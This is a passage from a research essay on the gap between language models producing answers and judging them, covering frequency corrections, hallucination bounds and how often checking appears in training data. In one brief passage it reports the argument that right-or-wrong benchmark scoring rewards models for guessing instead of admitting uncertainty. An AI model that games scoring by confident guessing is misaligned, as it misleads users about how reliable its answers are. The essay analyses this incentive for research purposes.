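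Their derivation starts with an idealised speaker who has beliefs about which answers are right. When asked for a right answer, the speaker never gives one that it believes is wrong. When asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one that it believes is right. For any answer y:

- V(y) is the probability the speaker gives to y being right.
- a(y) is the average chance that it chooses y when asked for a right answer, if it believes y is right.
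- b(y) is the average chance that it chooses y when asked for a wrong answer, if it believes y is wrong.

The chance G(y) of producing y as a right answer, and the chance W(y) of producing it as a wrong one, are then

G(y) = V(y) × a(y)

W(y) = [1 − V(y)] × b(y)

Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

V(y) / [1 − V(y)] = [G(y) / W(y)] × [b(y) / a(y)]

The left side is the odds that y is right. If a common phrase is equally common as a right and as a wrong answer, b(y) / a(y) is about 1 and drops out. Taking logarithms then gives the frequency correction:

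ln(V(y) / [1 − V(y)]) ≈ ln G(y) − ln W(y)

As a made-up example, suppose the speaker is 99% sure that helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and gives hydrogen, which isn't one, a 5% chance of being one. Suppose also that a and b are both 0.4 for helium and hydrogen but 0.002 for oganesson.

| Answer | V | G, as a right answer | W, as a wrong answer | G / W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.004 | 99 |
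| Oganesson | 0.99 | 0.00198 | 0.00002 | 99 |
| Hydrogen | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.053 |

The speaker is 200 times as likely to say helium as oganesson, although it is equally sure of both. It is also ten times as likely to say hydrogen as oganesson, although it believes hydrogen is wrong. Dividing G by W restores the right order. Both noble gases get odds of 99 to 1, which match the speaker's original 99% confidence, and hydrogen gets odds of about 1 to 19.

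Rodriguez and colleagues cannot measure b(y) / a(y) in a real model, and they acknowledge that they only assume it is close to 1. It may well be far from 1. There are far more things that aren't noble gases than things that are, so each wrong answer should get a smaller share. But if the ratio is the same for every answer to a question, it shifts all the corrected scores equally and doesn't change their order.

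The derivation fits what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers and reversed sentences, where improbable outputs reduced accuracy more than improbable inputs did. A model has to write a rare word to answer "oganesson", but if it is asked whether oganesson is a noble gas, it reads that word and writes only "yes" or "no". Changing an open question into a yes-or-no question moves the rare text from the output to the input. If this is an important cause of the gap, the gap should be widest for right answers that people seldom write.

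### Testing the correction

Rodriguez and colleagues estimated W in two ways. In the first, they asked the model for a wrong answer and measured how likely it was to give y. In the second, they replaced W with the probability of y when no question comes before it, which McCoy and colleagues call output probability.

The tasks were of three kinds: naming members of a category, such as a kind of furniture; writing short Python programs from the HumanEval test; and following detailed instructions from the IFEval test, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. The measure was how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50% whether the score comes from producing or judging, so this comparison avoids the problem with the basketball figures. The table shows results for the models before any further training, using the better of the two corrections.

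| Task and model | Score for producing | Corrected score for producing | Score for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming members of a category, Gemma-2-9b | 66.9% | 81.2% | 94.9% |
| Writing Python, Gemma-4-31b | 65.7% | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| Following instructions, Gemma-2-9b | 57.5% | 81.0% | 78.4% |

The correction removed about half of the gap on the category task, which is the closest to factual recall. Uncommon phrasing therefore explains part of the difference between judging and producing, but a 14-point gap remains.

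The other two tasks are less informative. In the Python task, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct programs to capital letters, which was meant to make the programs unlikely but still correct. Any correction that favours unlikely text should therefore favour the correct programs. The second correction raised the ranking score on this task but lowered the correlation with the model's judgments from 34 to 22. The researchers nonetheless describe an improvement on every task.

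In the instruction task, the score for producing an answer is the probability of the whole answer, which falls with each added word. A short email that leaves out most of the placeholders can therefore score higher than a complete one. This length penalty has little to do with how common the content is, and subtracting the probability of the same text without the instructions removes much of it.

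Rodriguez and colleagues also used the correction in a training method called FLORA. Given two answers to the same question, FLORA trains the model to give the higher corrected score to the answer the model judges more favourably. It also trains on examples with known right answers. The next table compares the better of FLORA's two versions with their reimplementation of RankAlign.

| Task and model | Right answers ranked higher, RankAlign | Right answers ranked higher, FLORA | Correlation, RankAlign | Correlation, FLORA |
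|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma | 74.9% | 85.1% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 75.4% | 79.6% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Python, Gemma | 86.9% | 94.2% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Python, Qwen | 90.2% | 88.9% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Categories, Gemma | 91.6% | 92.5% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Categories, Qwen | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

FLORA did clearly better on the instruction task and on Python with Gemma, but the two methods were about equal elsewhere. Its advantage was smallest on short answers like helium and oganesson, the kind of case that prompted the correction. The Python results are suspect because a model could learn from the training examples that capital letters mean a correct program. Ordinary training on the same examples raised Qwen's ranking score from 65.7% to 94.1%, more than either method did.

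All these scores are for fixed lists of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the answer a model would give became more accurate. In most uses, helium is enough to answer the question, and oganesson's rank doesn't matter.

### Judges and plausible mistakes

A model that judges an answer doesn't have to write a rare phrase, but it may still accept a likely one too readily. *RankAlign* contains some evidence of this. Before training, Gemma-2-2B tended to accept wrong answers more readily when it was more likely to produce them. Among wrong answers, the correlation between its scores for accepting and producing an answer was 0.45 for categories and 0.37 for synonyms.

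These correlations do not prove that the model favoured common phrases, because some wrong answers are closer to being right than others. The category test deliberately included wrong answers that varied in similarity to the right one, so both scores may partly reflect that similarity. A better test would compare common and rare wrong answers that people consider equally wrong.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar weakness in much stronger models by asking which song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart. The wrong song was either a random one from the top ten or the one that held the same position in a nearby week. Models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often. The difference was greatest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks.

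Partial memory would produce this result, just as someone who remembers only the month of a birthday will accept any date in that month. Familiarity would produce it in much the same way, since a song that reached number three in one week has probably appeared in text alongside that position and a nearby date. The chart results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Some models also leaned towards accepting statements. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of right statements about the share index, basketball and the lottery but rejected only 64% of wrong ones. With more reasoning, it accepted 90% of the right statements and rejected 61% of the wrong ones. In the mini version, acceptance of right statements rose from 71% to 91%, while rejection of wrong ones fell from 54% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't show this bias, and was about as good at accepting right statements as at rejecting wrong ones.

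More reasoning barely changed how often any model produced the right answer, as expected if facts depend on memory rather than computation. Writing out steps had helped models with ciphers and sums, but a model can't work out a forgotten basketball score from the date of the game.

A model that doesn't remember the answer may rely on what such questions are usually like. In one reply about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that exact statements in prompts of this kind often match the records, and it accepted the numbers it was given. This kind of format familiarity gives no information about the draw itself.

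Getting a second opinion from another model helps less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong basketball score 17.2% of the time, 2.3 times the rate expected under independence. Some of this overlap must come from old or obscure games that are hard for any model. Both models may also find the same wrong scores plausible.

### Generation errors and validity judgments

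Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a general relation between producing errors and recognising them. Their theorem covers base models, before any later tuning. In its simplest form, without a prompt, plausible texts belong either to a set V of valid ones or to a set E of errors, and

e ≥ 2m − |V| / |E| − δ

Here e is the probability that the model generates an error, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets. The quantity m is the model's error rate on a classification test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors, each equally likely to be drawn. The theorem assumes that the training distribution contains only valid texts.

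This test uses only the probability the model gives each text. A text counts as accepted if that probability is above 1 / |E|, and otherwise as rejected. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted texts under the model and under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on prediction keeps this difference small.

The proof of this simple form is short. Since the test is half valid texts and half errors, 2m is the share of valid texts rejected plus the share of errors accepted. Every accepted error has a probability above 1 / |E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of E. The rate at which it generates rejected texts differs from their rate in training by at most δ. Each rejected valid text has a probability of at most 1 / |E|, so together they make up at most |V| / |E| of what the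 model generates, and the other rejected texts it generates are errors. Adding the rates of accepted and rejected errors gives the theorem.

For questions about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues count both the right date and "I don't know" as valid, and the other 364 dates as wrong. With prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, which here is 2 / 364, or about 0.5%. A model that misclassifies 25% of the test must therefore have a generation error rate of at least 49.5% minus δ.

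The factor of two matches the correction for guessing. A guesser is wrong about half the time on a balanced test but nearly always wrong about a birthday. Apart from the two small terms, the theorem can be rewritten as

accuracy at producing ≤ 2 × (accuracy at classifying) − 1

and the right side is the formula that turned 84% into 68% for basketball scores. For multiple-choice questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues proved a related bound in which the factor is 2(1 − 1/C). With two options, the factor is 1, so the difference that comes from guessing disappears.

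The theorem does not imply that models are better at answering yes-or-no questions than open ones. It concerns a threshold on the probability of producing an answer, and a model's yes-or-no reply can disagree with that probability, as the poodle and the olive show. The errors in the test are also random, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model can reject its own most convincing mistakes. Later tuning can make δ large, and a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

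A second theorem connects errors to familiarity for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by seeing them. If 20% of the training examples are facts that appear only once, a base model should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of questions about patternless facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier lower bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the newer version allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer.

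The errors come from facts that never appear in the training data, not from those that appear once. Alan Turing showed that the share of facts that appear once estimates how often the next fact will be one that hasn't appeared at all. The full bound subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which leaves a bound of about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points, and the bound is about 18%. Both bounds are before subtracting δ.

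Kalai and colleagues also explain why later tuning doesn't stop models from answering when they are unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mainly score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. This could create an apparent gap between producing and judging even in a perfectly consistent model. Suppose the model's best guess at a birthday has a 20% chance of being right. It should give that date on such a test, but if someone then asks whether the date is correct, it should say no.

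## Whether checking is rarer than solving in training text

People publish answers more readily than they publish checks. Someone who spots a mistake in their own work usually corrects it, and the version that reaches the web shows no sign of the check. If training text therefore contains less checking than solving, the strong familiarity claim predicts that models will be worse at checking, even when it takes far fewer steps. It is plausible that checking is rarer, but confirming it would require defining checking and counting how often it appears.

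### What to count

Marked homework, code reviews, referee reports, true-or-false quizzes and published corrections all contain checking, but some are much more common on the web than others. Programmers review a lot of code in public, whereas schools rarely publish marked homework and most journals keep referee reports private. These sources also differ in how closely they resemble a request such as "is this solution correct?". A true-or-false quiz has almost exactly that form, while a code reviewer often accepts that a program works and suggests ways to tidy it. Checking also happens inside solutions, as when someone solves an equation and substitutes the answer back in.

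The result also depends on the unit. Here are four invented web pages:

| Page | Problems solved | Tokens of solving | Answers checked | Tokens of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet with 40 solved equations | 40 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Forum thread correcting one solution | 1 | 200 | 1 | 600 |
| True-or-false quiz with 100 statements | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Worked solution that ends with a check | 1 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
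| Total | 42 | 2,500 | 102 | 1,830 |

Solving and checking are equally common by document, since three pages contain each. Solving is more common by tokens, and checking is more common by number of problems. Tokens are probably the best measure of practice, because training adjusts the model at every token. But only 100 of the quiz's 1,200 tokens are verdicts, and the rest state the claims.

Checks inside a solution are especially hard to define. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts only sentences that test something the model has already stated, so it includes "Let me plug this back into the equation to see if it works" but not "Let me think again". Lu and colleagues used a much looser rule for the rates they reported for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. They counted a solution as containing a check if it used any of 17 phrases, including "wait", "mistake" and "hold on". A solution to a problem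 about how long passengers wait for a bus would count even if it checked nothing. Their rates may therefore be too high, although the phrase list can hardly explain why Qwen3's rate was so much higher than Llama3's.

### The nearest thing to a count

No published study seems to have counted how often checking appears in training text compared with solving. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to label 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two public collections of mathematical web text. The labels covered four habits: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They report that verification and backtracking were infrequent even in these collections. But they did not count solutions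 in the same documents, so the ratio of checking to solving can't be calculated from their results.

The Hugging Face dataset *open web math raw 733334 766668*, by the user Asap7772, has labels for both solving and checking. For each page of OpenWebMath, a model recorded whether the page contains a problem, whether it contains a solution, and how many times the writer checks their own work. The dataset has no totals or description. Of the 16 pages in the site's preview, 12 are labeled as having a solution and two as having verification. With so few pages, the true share with verification could be anything from about 2% to 38%.

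The labels are also doubtful. The 12 pages labelled as containing a solution include a blog post about the Kindle and a guide to laying out web pages, and only eight of them are also labelled as containing a problem. One of the two pages labelled as containing verification comes from Code Review, a site where programmers comment on each other's work. A programmer had written a program to find the largest palindromic prime below 1,000 and wanted comments on it. The labelling model counted as verification the programmer's remark that the program correctly gives 929. It had no category for the reviewers' comments, which make the page a good example of checking. On the other page, the model counted a claim that an algorithm works as a check that it works.

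Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, searched OpenWebMath for phrases that people might use when they notice a mistake or change their approach. Many of the matches were in forum threads, where several users discussed a problem, tried different methods and corrected each other. Yeo and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought may originate in such conversations, but they point out that forums supply much of OpenWebMath. A count of people checking their own work would miss the checking that forum users do for each other.

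Corrections of facts may be even rarer. Davidson and colleagues argue that new information rarely comes with a statement that the old information is now wrong. For example, a news report that names a new minister seldom adds that naming the previous one is now incorrect. They give no count, but they used invented facts to show what can result. Models went on accepting the old answers after learning the new ones.

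Fewer mathematical documents probably include a check of their author's own work than include a solution. Nobody knows how large the difference is, and the result could change if the comparison included quizzes, reviews and replies from other people.

### Adding checks to the text

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether more text of this kind changes what a model can do. They began with two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the number game Countdown, in which a player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

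Both models played the game poorly at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached an accuracy of about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often from the start. The researchers then prepared Llama in several ways before repeating the reinforcement learning.

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
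| Chains of thought with no content | About 30 to 35% |
| Solutions that include backtracking, alone or with other habits | About as good as Qwen, or better |
| Solutions with all four habits and wrong answers | The same as with right answers |
| Web text rich in the four habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Web text with few of these habits | Limited improvement |

The result with wrong answers best separates format from content. Those examples contained no correct solutions for Llama to learn, yet they helped it as much as correct ones did. The benefit must have come from the habit of writing in that way, which reinforcement learning then turned into better play.

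The two web collections had 8.3 million tokens each, less than 0.1% of the 14.7 billion in OpenWebMath, so a fairly small amount of text was enough to change how Llama learned. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document in both collections as a question, a line of thought and an answer. The difference between the collections therefore doesn't come from the layout or from Qwen's general style.

None of this isolates the effect of checking, however. Every set of Countdown examples that taught verification also taught backtracking, and the rich web text contained all four habits. The researchers had also told the model rewriting that text to include the habits, so the rewritten text had more of them than the original. The experiment measured only success at solving Countdown puzzles, so it doesn't show how accurately a model judges somebody else's answer.

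Gandhi and colleagues also noticed that Qwen's checks became less explicit as training went on. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It must still have been comparing each result with the target, but a count of checking phrases would not include those comparisons.

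### How often models check without being told to

A base model imitates its training text, so how often it checks its work gives an indirect estimate of how often such checks follow a problem in that text. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, which is three answers if it gave one per problem. Related models that were later trained to reason reflected far more often.

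Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in successful attempts, so a rate this low could prevent it from encouraging checks at all. In the Countdown experiments, each training round used 256 problems with four attempts at each. If a model wrote a check in 0.6% of its attempts, about six of those 1,024 attempts would contain one. If only a tenth of those six succeeded, training would reward a check less than once per round. These figures combine different models and tasks, but they show why a little extra text before reinforcement learning could make such a difference afterwards.

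Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes checks more common. Yeo and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 52.0% to 77.4%. But the word "recheck", which already appeared in the model's answers before training, became no more frequent. Yeo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills that a model already has. *SRPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that reflection, correction and backtracking gradually increased during training, and that its model started writing programs to check its mathematical solutions. The two experiments used different models and methods, and both rely partly on counting phrases typical of these behaviors.

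For reasoning-trained models, then, web text is only part of the relevant practice. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and if those contain many checks, it gets a lot of practice at checking that a count of web pages would miss. Most of that practice is in checking its own unfinished work. It may not always carry over to checking a finished answer from someone else, given that some reasoning-trained Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers.

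### Training a model to check

Researchers can also train models directly on checking. Critique fine-tuning trains a model on written criticisms of proposed answers instead of on the right answers alone. A generative verifier writes its reasoning and verdict as ordinary text, which makes checking a form of text prediction.

An early version of the idea appeared in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), whose verifiers gave only a probability that a solution was correct. A second model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier's scores determined which one to use. With small training sets, this worked no better than training a model to solve the problems. Checking a school mathematics problem takes little computation, so the complexity account does not explain why a verifier would need many examples. But the training labels were also imperfect, because a solution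 with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right answer, and a model has little chance to learn to discount such errors from a small set.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to check their own answers and then tested how well they solved problems. These models did about as well as models trained only to solve, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did better on every test. Their solutions were also much shorter. Practice at checking evidently carried over to solving, which is hard to explain if the two are separate skills learned from separate examples. One likely reason is that models often check an answer by solving the problem again, as Zhou and colleagues saw, so training them to check also gives them practice at solving.

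A comparison in *RankAlign* is less encouraging about checking practice. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on right answers in both formats, such as completing "A bee is a kind of" with "insect" and answering yes when asked whether a bee is an insect. The table shows how often the model, as a judge, scored a right answer above a wrong one. It also shows a score for producing right answers, which would be 100 if they were always the most likely next word and 50 if they were always the second most likely.

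| Task | Judging, before | Judging, after | Producing, before | Producing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 97.0% | 98.3% | 19.4 | 72.7 |
| Synonyms | 86.1% | 83.8% | 17.9 | 32.5 |

The same number of examples in each format made the model much better at producing answers but hardly any better at judging them. However, the correct verdict in every judging example was yes, so a model can learn to always say yes without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. On categories, it also had little room to improve. The amount of checking text is therefore too simple a measure, because a thousand approving verdicts may teach a model less than fifty verdicts that include some rejections.

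Checking can also shape a model's training without appearing in the text. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes solutions, checks them, and is trained further on those that pass. The new training text consists entirely of solutions. In one check, the model tries to work out the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. In another, it looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and in the last, it judges whether the answer is complete and solves the problem. Each check runs v times, and a solution must pass all 3v runs. With v = 3, a checker that accepts right answers 95% of the time would keep 0.95⁹ = 63% of them, and one that accepts wrong answers half the time would keep 0.5⁹ = 0.2% of those. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which is optimistic when one model repeats each check three times.

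AI companies disclose little about how much checking text their later training contains, but anyone can download some open datasets and measure the share in those. The research organisation IFM has published one such dataset, Pretrain-Behaviors, as part of its K2 Horizon datasets. It contains "behavior-focused" text, with subsets for reasoning, planning, games and rewritten formats. Its description does not give the share of checking text.

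### The same content in another format

Comparing two formats on the same content doesn't require counting how often each appears in training text, but it leaves unknown how common either format was. West and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a model may be able to generate something without being equally able to understand it. They tested this with language and images and found strong support overall, though the results varied between tasks.

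This is compatible with the finding that models learn to judge invented facts before they can produce them, because West and colleagues were comparing models with people. Suppose a person produces the right answer to 60% of some questions and judges 95% of proposed answers correctly, while a model scores 70% and 85%. The model is better at judging than at producing, as Davidson and colleagues found. It is also better than the person at producing and worse at judging, which is the paradox. Neither finding shows which format was rarer in training.

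Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, start from the idea in psychology that a child may fail a test because of what it requires besides the ability being tested. In one comparison, they tested the same ability by having a model either produce an answer or choose between given answers, and they treat producing an answer as more demanding. The problems included digit puzzles and questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as working out the prices of a chair and a coat that cost $13 together. If the demands of the format cause failures, the difference between the two formats should be larger for less capable models. Hu and Frank conclude that such demands mask the capabilities of smaller models.

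In their other comparison, the researchers either asked a model which word ends a passage or read off the probability it gave to that word. Asking was the more demanding format, because the model had to understand the question as well as know the word. A yes-or-no question therefore spares the model from writing the answer but adds a question that a weak model may not handle well.

The wording of the check matters in stronger models too. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. They covered 491 concepts and corrected the agreement rates for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

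Models averaged 0.89 when they gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, but 0.60 when they listed several examples. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered its own question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, each with a standard error of about 0.15.

These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way both times gets full marks. In a medical test based on errors that physicians had confirmed, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the errors. A small gap between producing and checking can therefore mean that the model makes the same mistakes in both.

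### Three rivals to rarity

Even if checking is rare in training text and models are bad at it, the cause could be the training objective rather than the rarity. Models are trained to predict the next token, and a verdict is usually a tiny part of the text. If every solution on the web came with a mark, verdicts would be as common as solutions, but a 200-token solution would still contribute 200 predictions to the training loss and a one-token mark only one. If this is the main problem, giving verdicts more weight during training should help without any new text. The small model that learned to rank Hamiltonian cycles but never wrote one shows how much a model's abilities can depend on what training rewards.

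The answer format usually favours checking, since a verdict takes one word and a solution may take thousands. So the format can't explain why GPT-4 was bad at checking colourings, unless the question itself confused it. A fair comparison would use the same kind of answer for both tasks, for instance by having the model choose between two colourings instead of writing one.

Acceptance bias is a tendency to say yes or no regardless of the answer. Psychologists separate such a bias from the ability to tell two things apart with a method called signal detection theory. It supposes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts every answer above a threshold. If the impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the curves is

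d′ = z(T) − z(F)

where T is the share of right answers accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A stricter threshold lowers T and F but leaves d′ unchanged. The table applies this formula to the rates that Stechly and colleagues and Nie and colleagues reported.

| Checker and material | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
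|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld plans | 84.5% | 18.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4, graph colourings | 4.2% | 6.5% | −0.2 |
| o3, very hard questions | 78% | 45% | 0.9 |
| o3-mini, very hard questions | 97% | 87% | 0.75 |

GPT-4 could not tell good colourings from bad ones at any threshold, so its problem was not only a bias. The other two models seem to have had some ability to do so. The gap between the two acceptance rates was more than three times as wide for o3 as for o3-mini, but their d′ values are close. On this measure, o3 was stricter than o3-mini but only slightly better at telling good colourings from bad ones. The calculation assumes bell curves, and rates as high as 97% make d′ imprecise, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

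The bias can also grow with repetition. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked and revised their answers several times. Over the rounds, they rejected fewer wrong answers and accepted more of them. Larger models were not consistently better at checking. Some of the decline probably comes from selection, since most problems left the process early and the remaining ones were harder.

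The three rival explanations don't easily account for why the same check is harder on unfamiliar content. The training objective and the form of the answer are the same for ordinary and disguised Blocksworld, and for solutions in base 10 and base 9. Acceptance bias can't explain PaLM-2's difficulty with grading sums in base 9, because the model had to choose between two solutions and so couldn't accept or reject both. There is therefore fairly good evidence that content familiarity affects checking. The evidence for format familiarity is weaker, because no experiment has changed the amount of checking text while keeping the content, the training objective and the form of the answer the same.

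### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could run such an experiment by training a small model from scratch on text in which they have counted the examples of checking and solving. Starting from an existing model would take less computation, but that model would already have been trained on an unknown number of questions like "is this correct?". The experiment would vary three things.

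- **Cost of checking.** Colouring a graph is harder than checking a colouring. Enciphering a word with a table of letters takes about as many steps as checking the result.
- **Content frequency.** Each task would come in two equally complex versions, such as two random cipher tables or two sets of symbols for writing down a graph. A coin toss would decide which version appears 100,000 times in training and which appears 2,000 times.
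- **Format frequency.** In one training mixture, 90% of the examples would ask for a solution and 10% for a verdict. The other mixture would reverse these shares.

Half of the proposed answers should be wrong, and the wrong ones should include near misses, so that the model can't succeed by always saying yes or by rejecting nonsense. Because a verdict is shorter than a solution, the researchers would have to run one version with equal numbers of examples and another with equal numbers of tokens. These are the predictions for checking:

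| Account | More checking examples | More common content | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong familiarity claim | Better | Better | No difference |
| Weak familiarity claim | Better | Better | No prediction |
| Complexity account | No difference | No difference | Better |

The most informative case is a check that requires little computation, on common content, in the mixture with few checking examples. The complexity account predicts that the model will check colourings better than it produces them. The strong claim predicts the opposite, because the model has had nine times as much training on producing them.

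Three additions to the experiment would test the rival explanations. If the training objective is the obstacle, counting each verdict 100 times as heavily in training should improve checking as much as adding more examples does. If the answer format is responsible, most of the difference between solving and checking should disappear when the model chooses between two answers in both tasks. To test for acceptance bias, the researchers could reduce the share of wrong answers in training from 50% to 10%. A pure bias would make the model accept both right and wrong answers more often, without changing d′.

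With 1,000 test problems in each condition, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy. It would also need several training runs per mixture, since two runs on the same text can give different models.

A cheaper study could use existing models with published training text, such as OLMo. Song and colleagues suggested that most of their models failed at checking Sudoku because people rarely write about checking it. Researchers could count how often the training text shows Sudoku puzzles being solved and how often it shows them being checked, do the same for school mathematics, and see whether the ratios match the models' performance. A match would be weak evidence, because Sudoku and mathematics differ in many other ways. But if examples of checking Sudoku were common, that would count against Song and colleagues' explanation.
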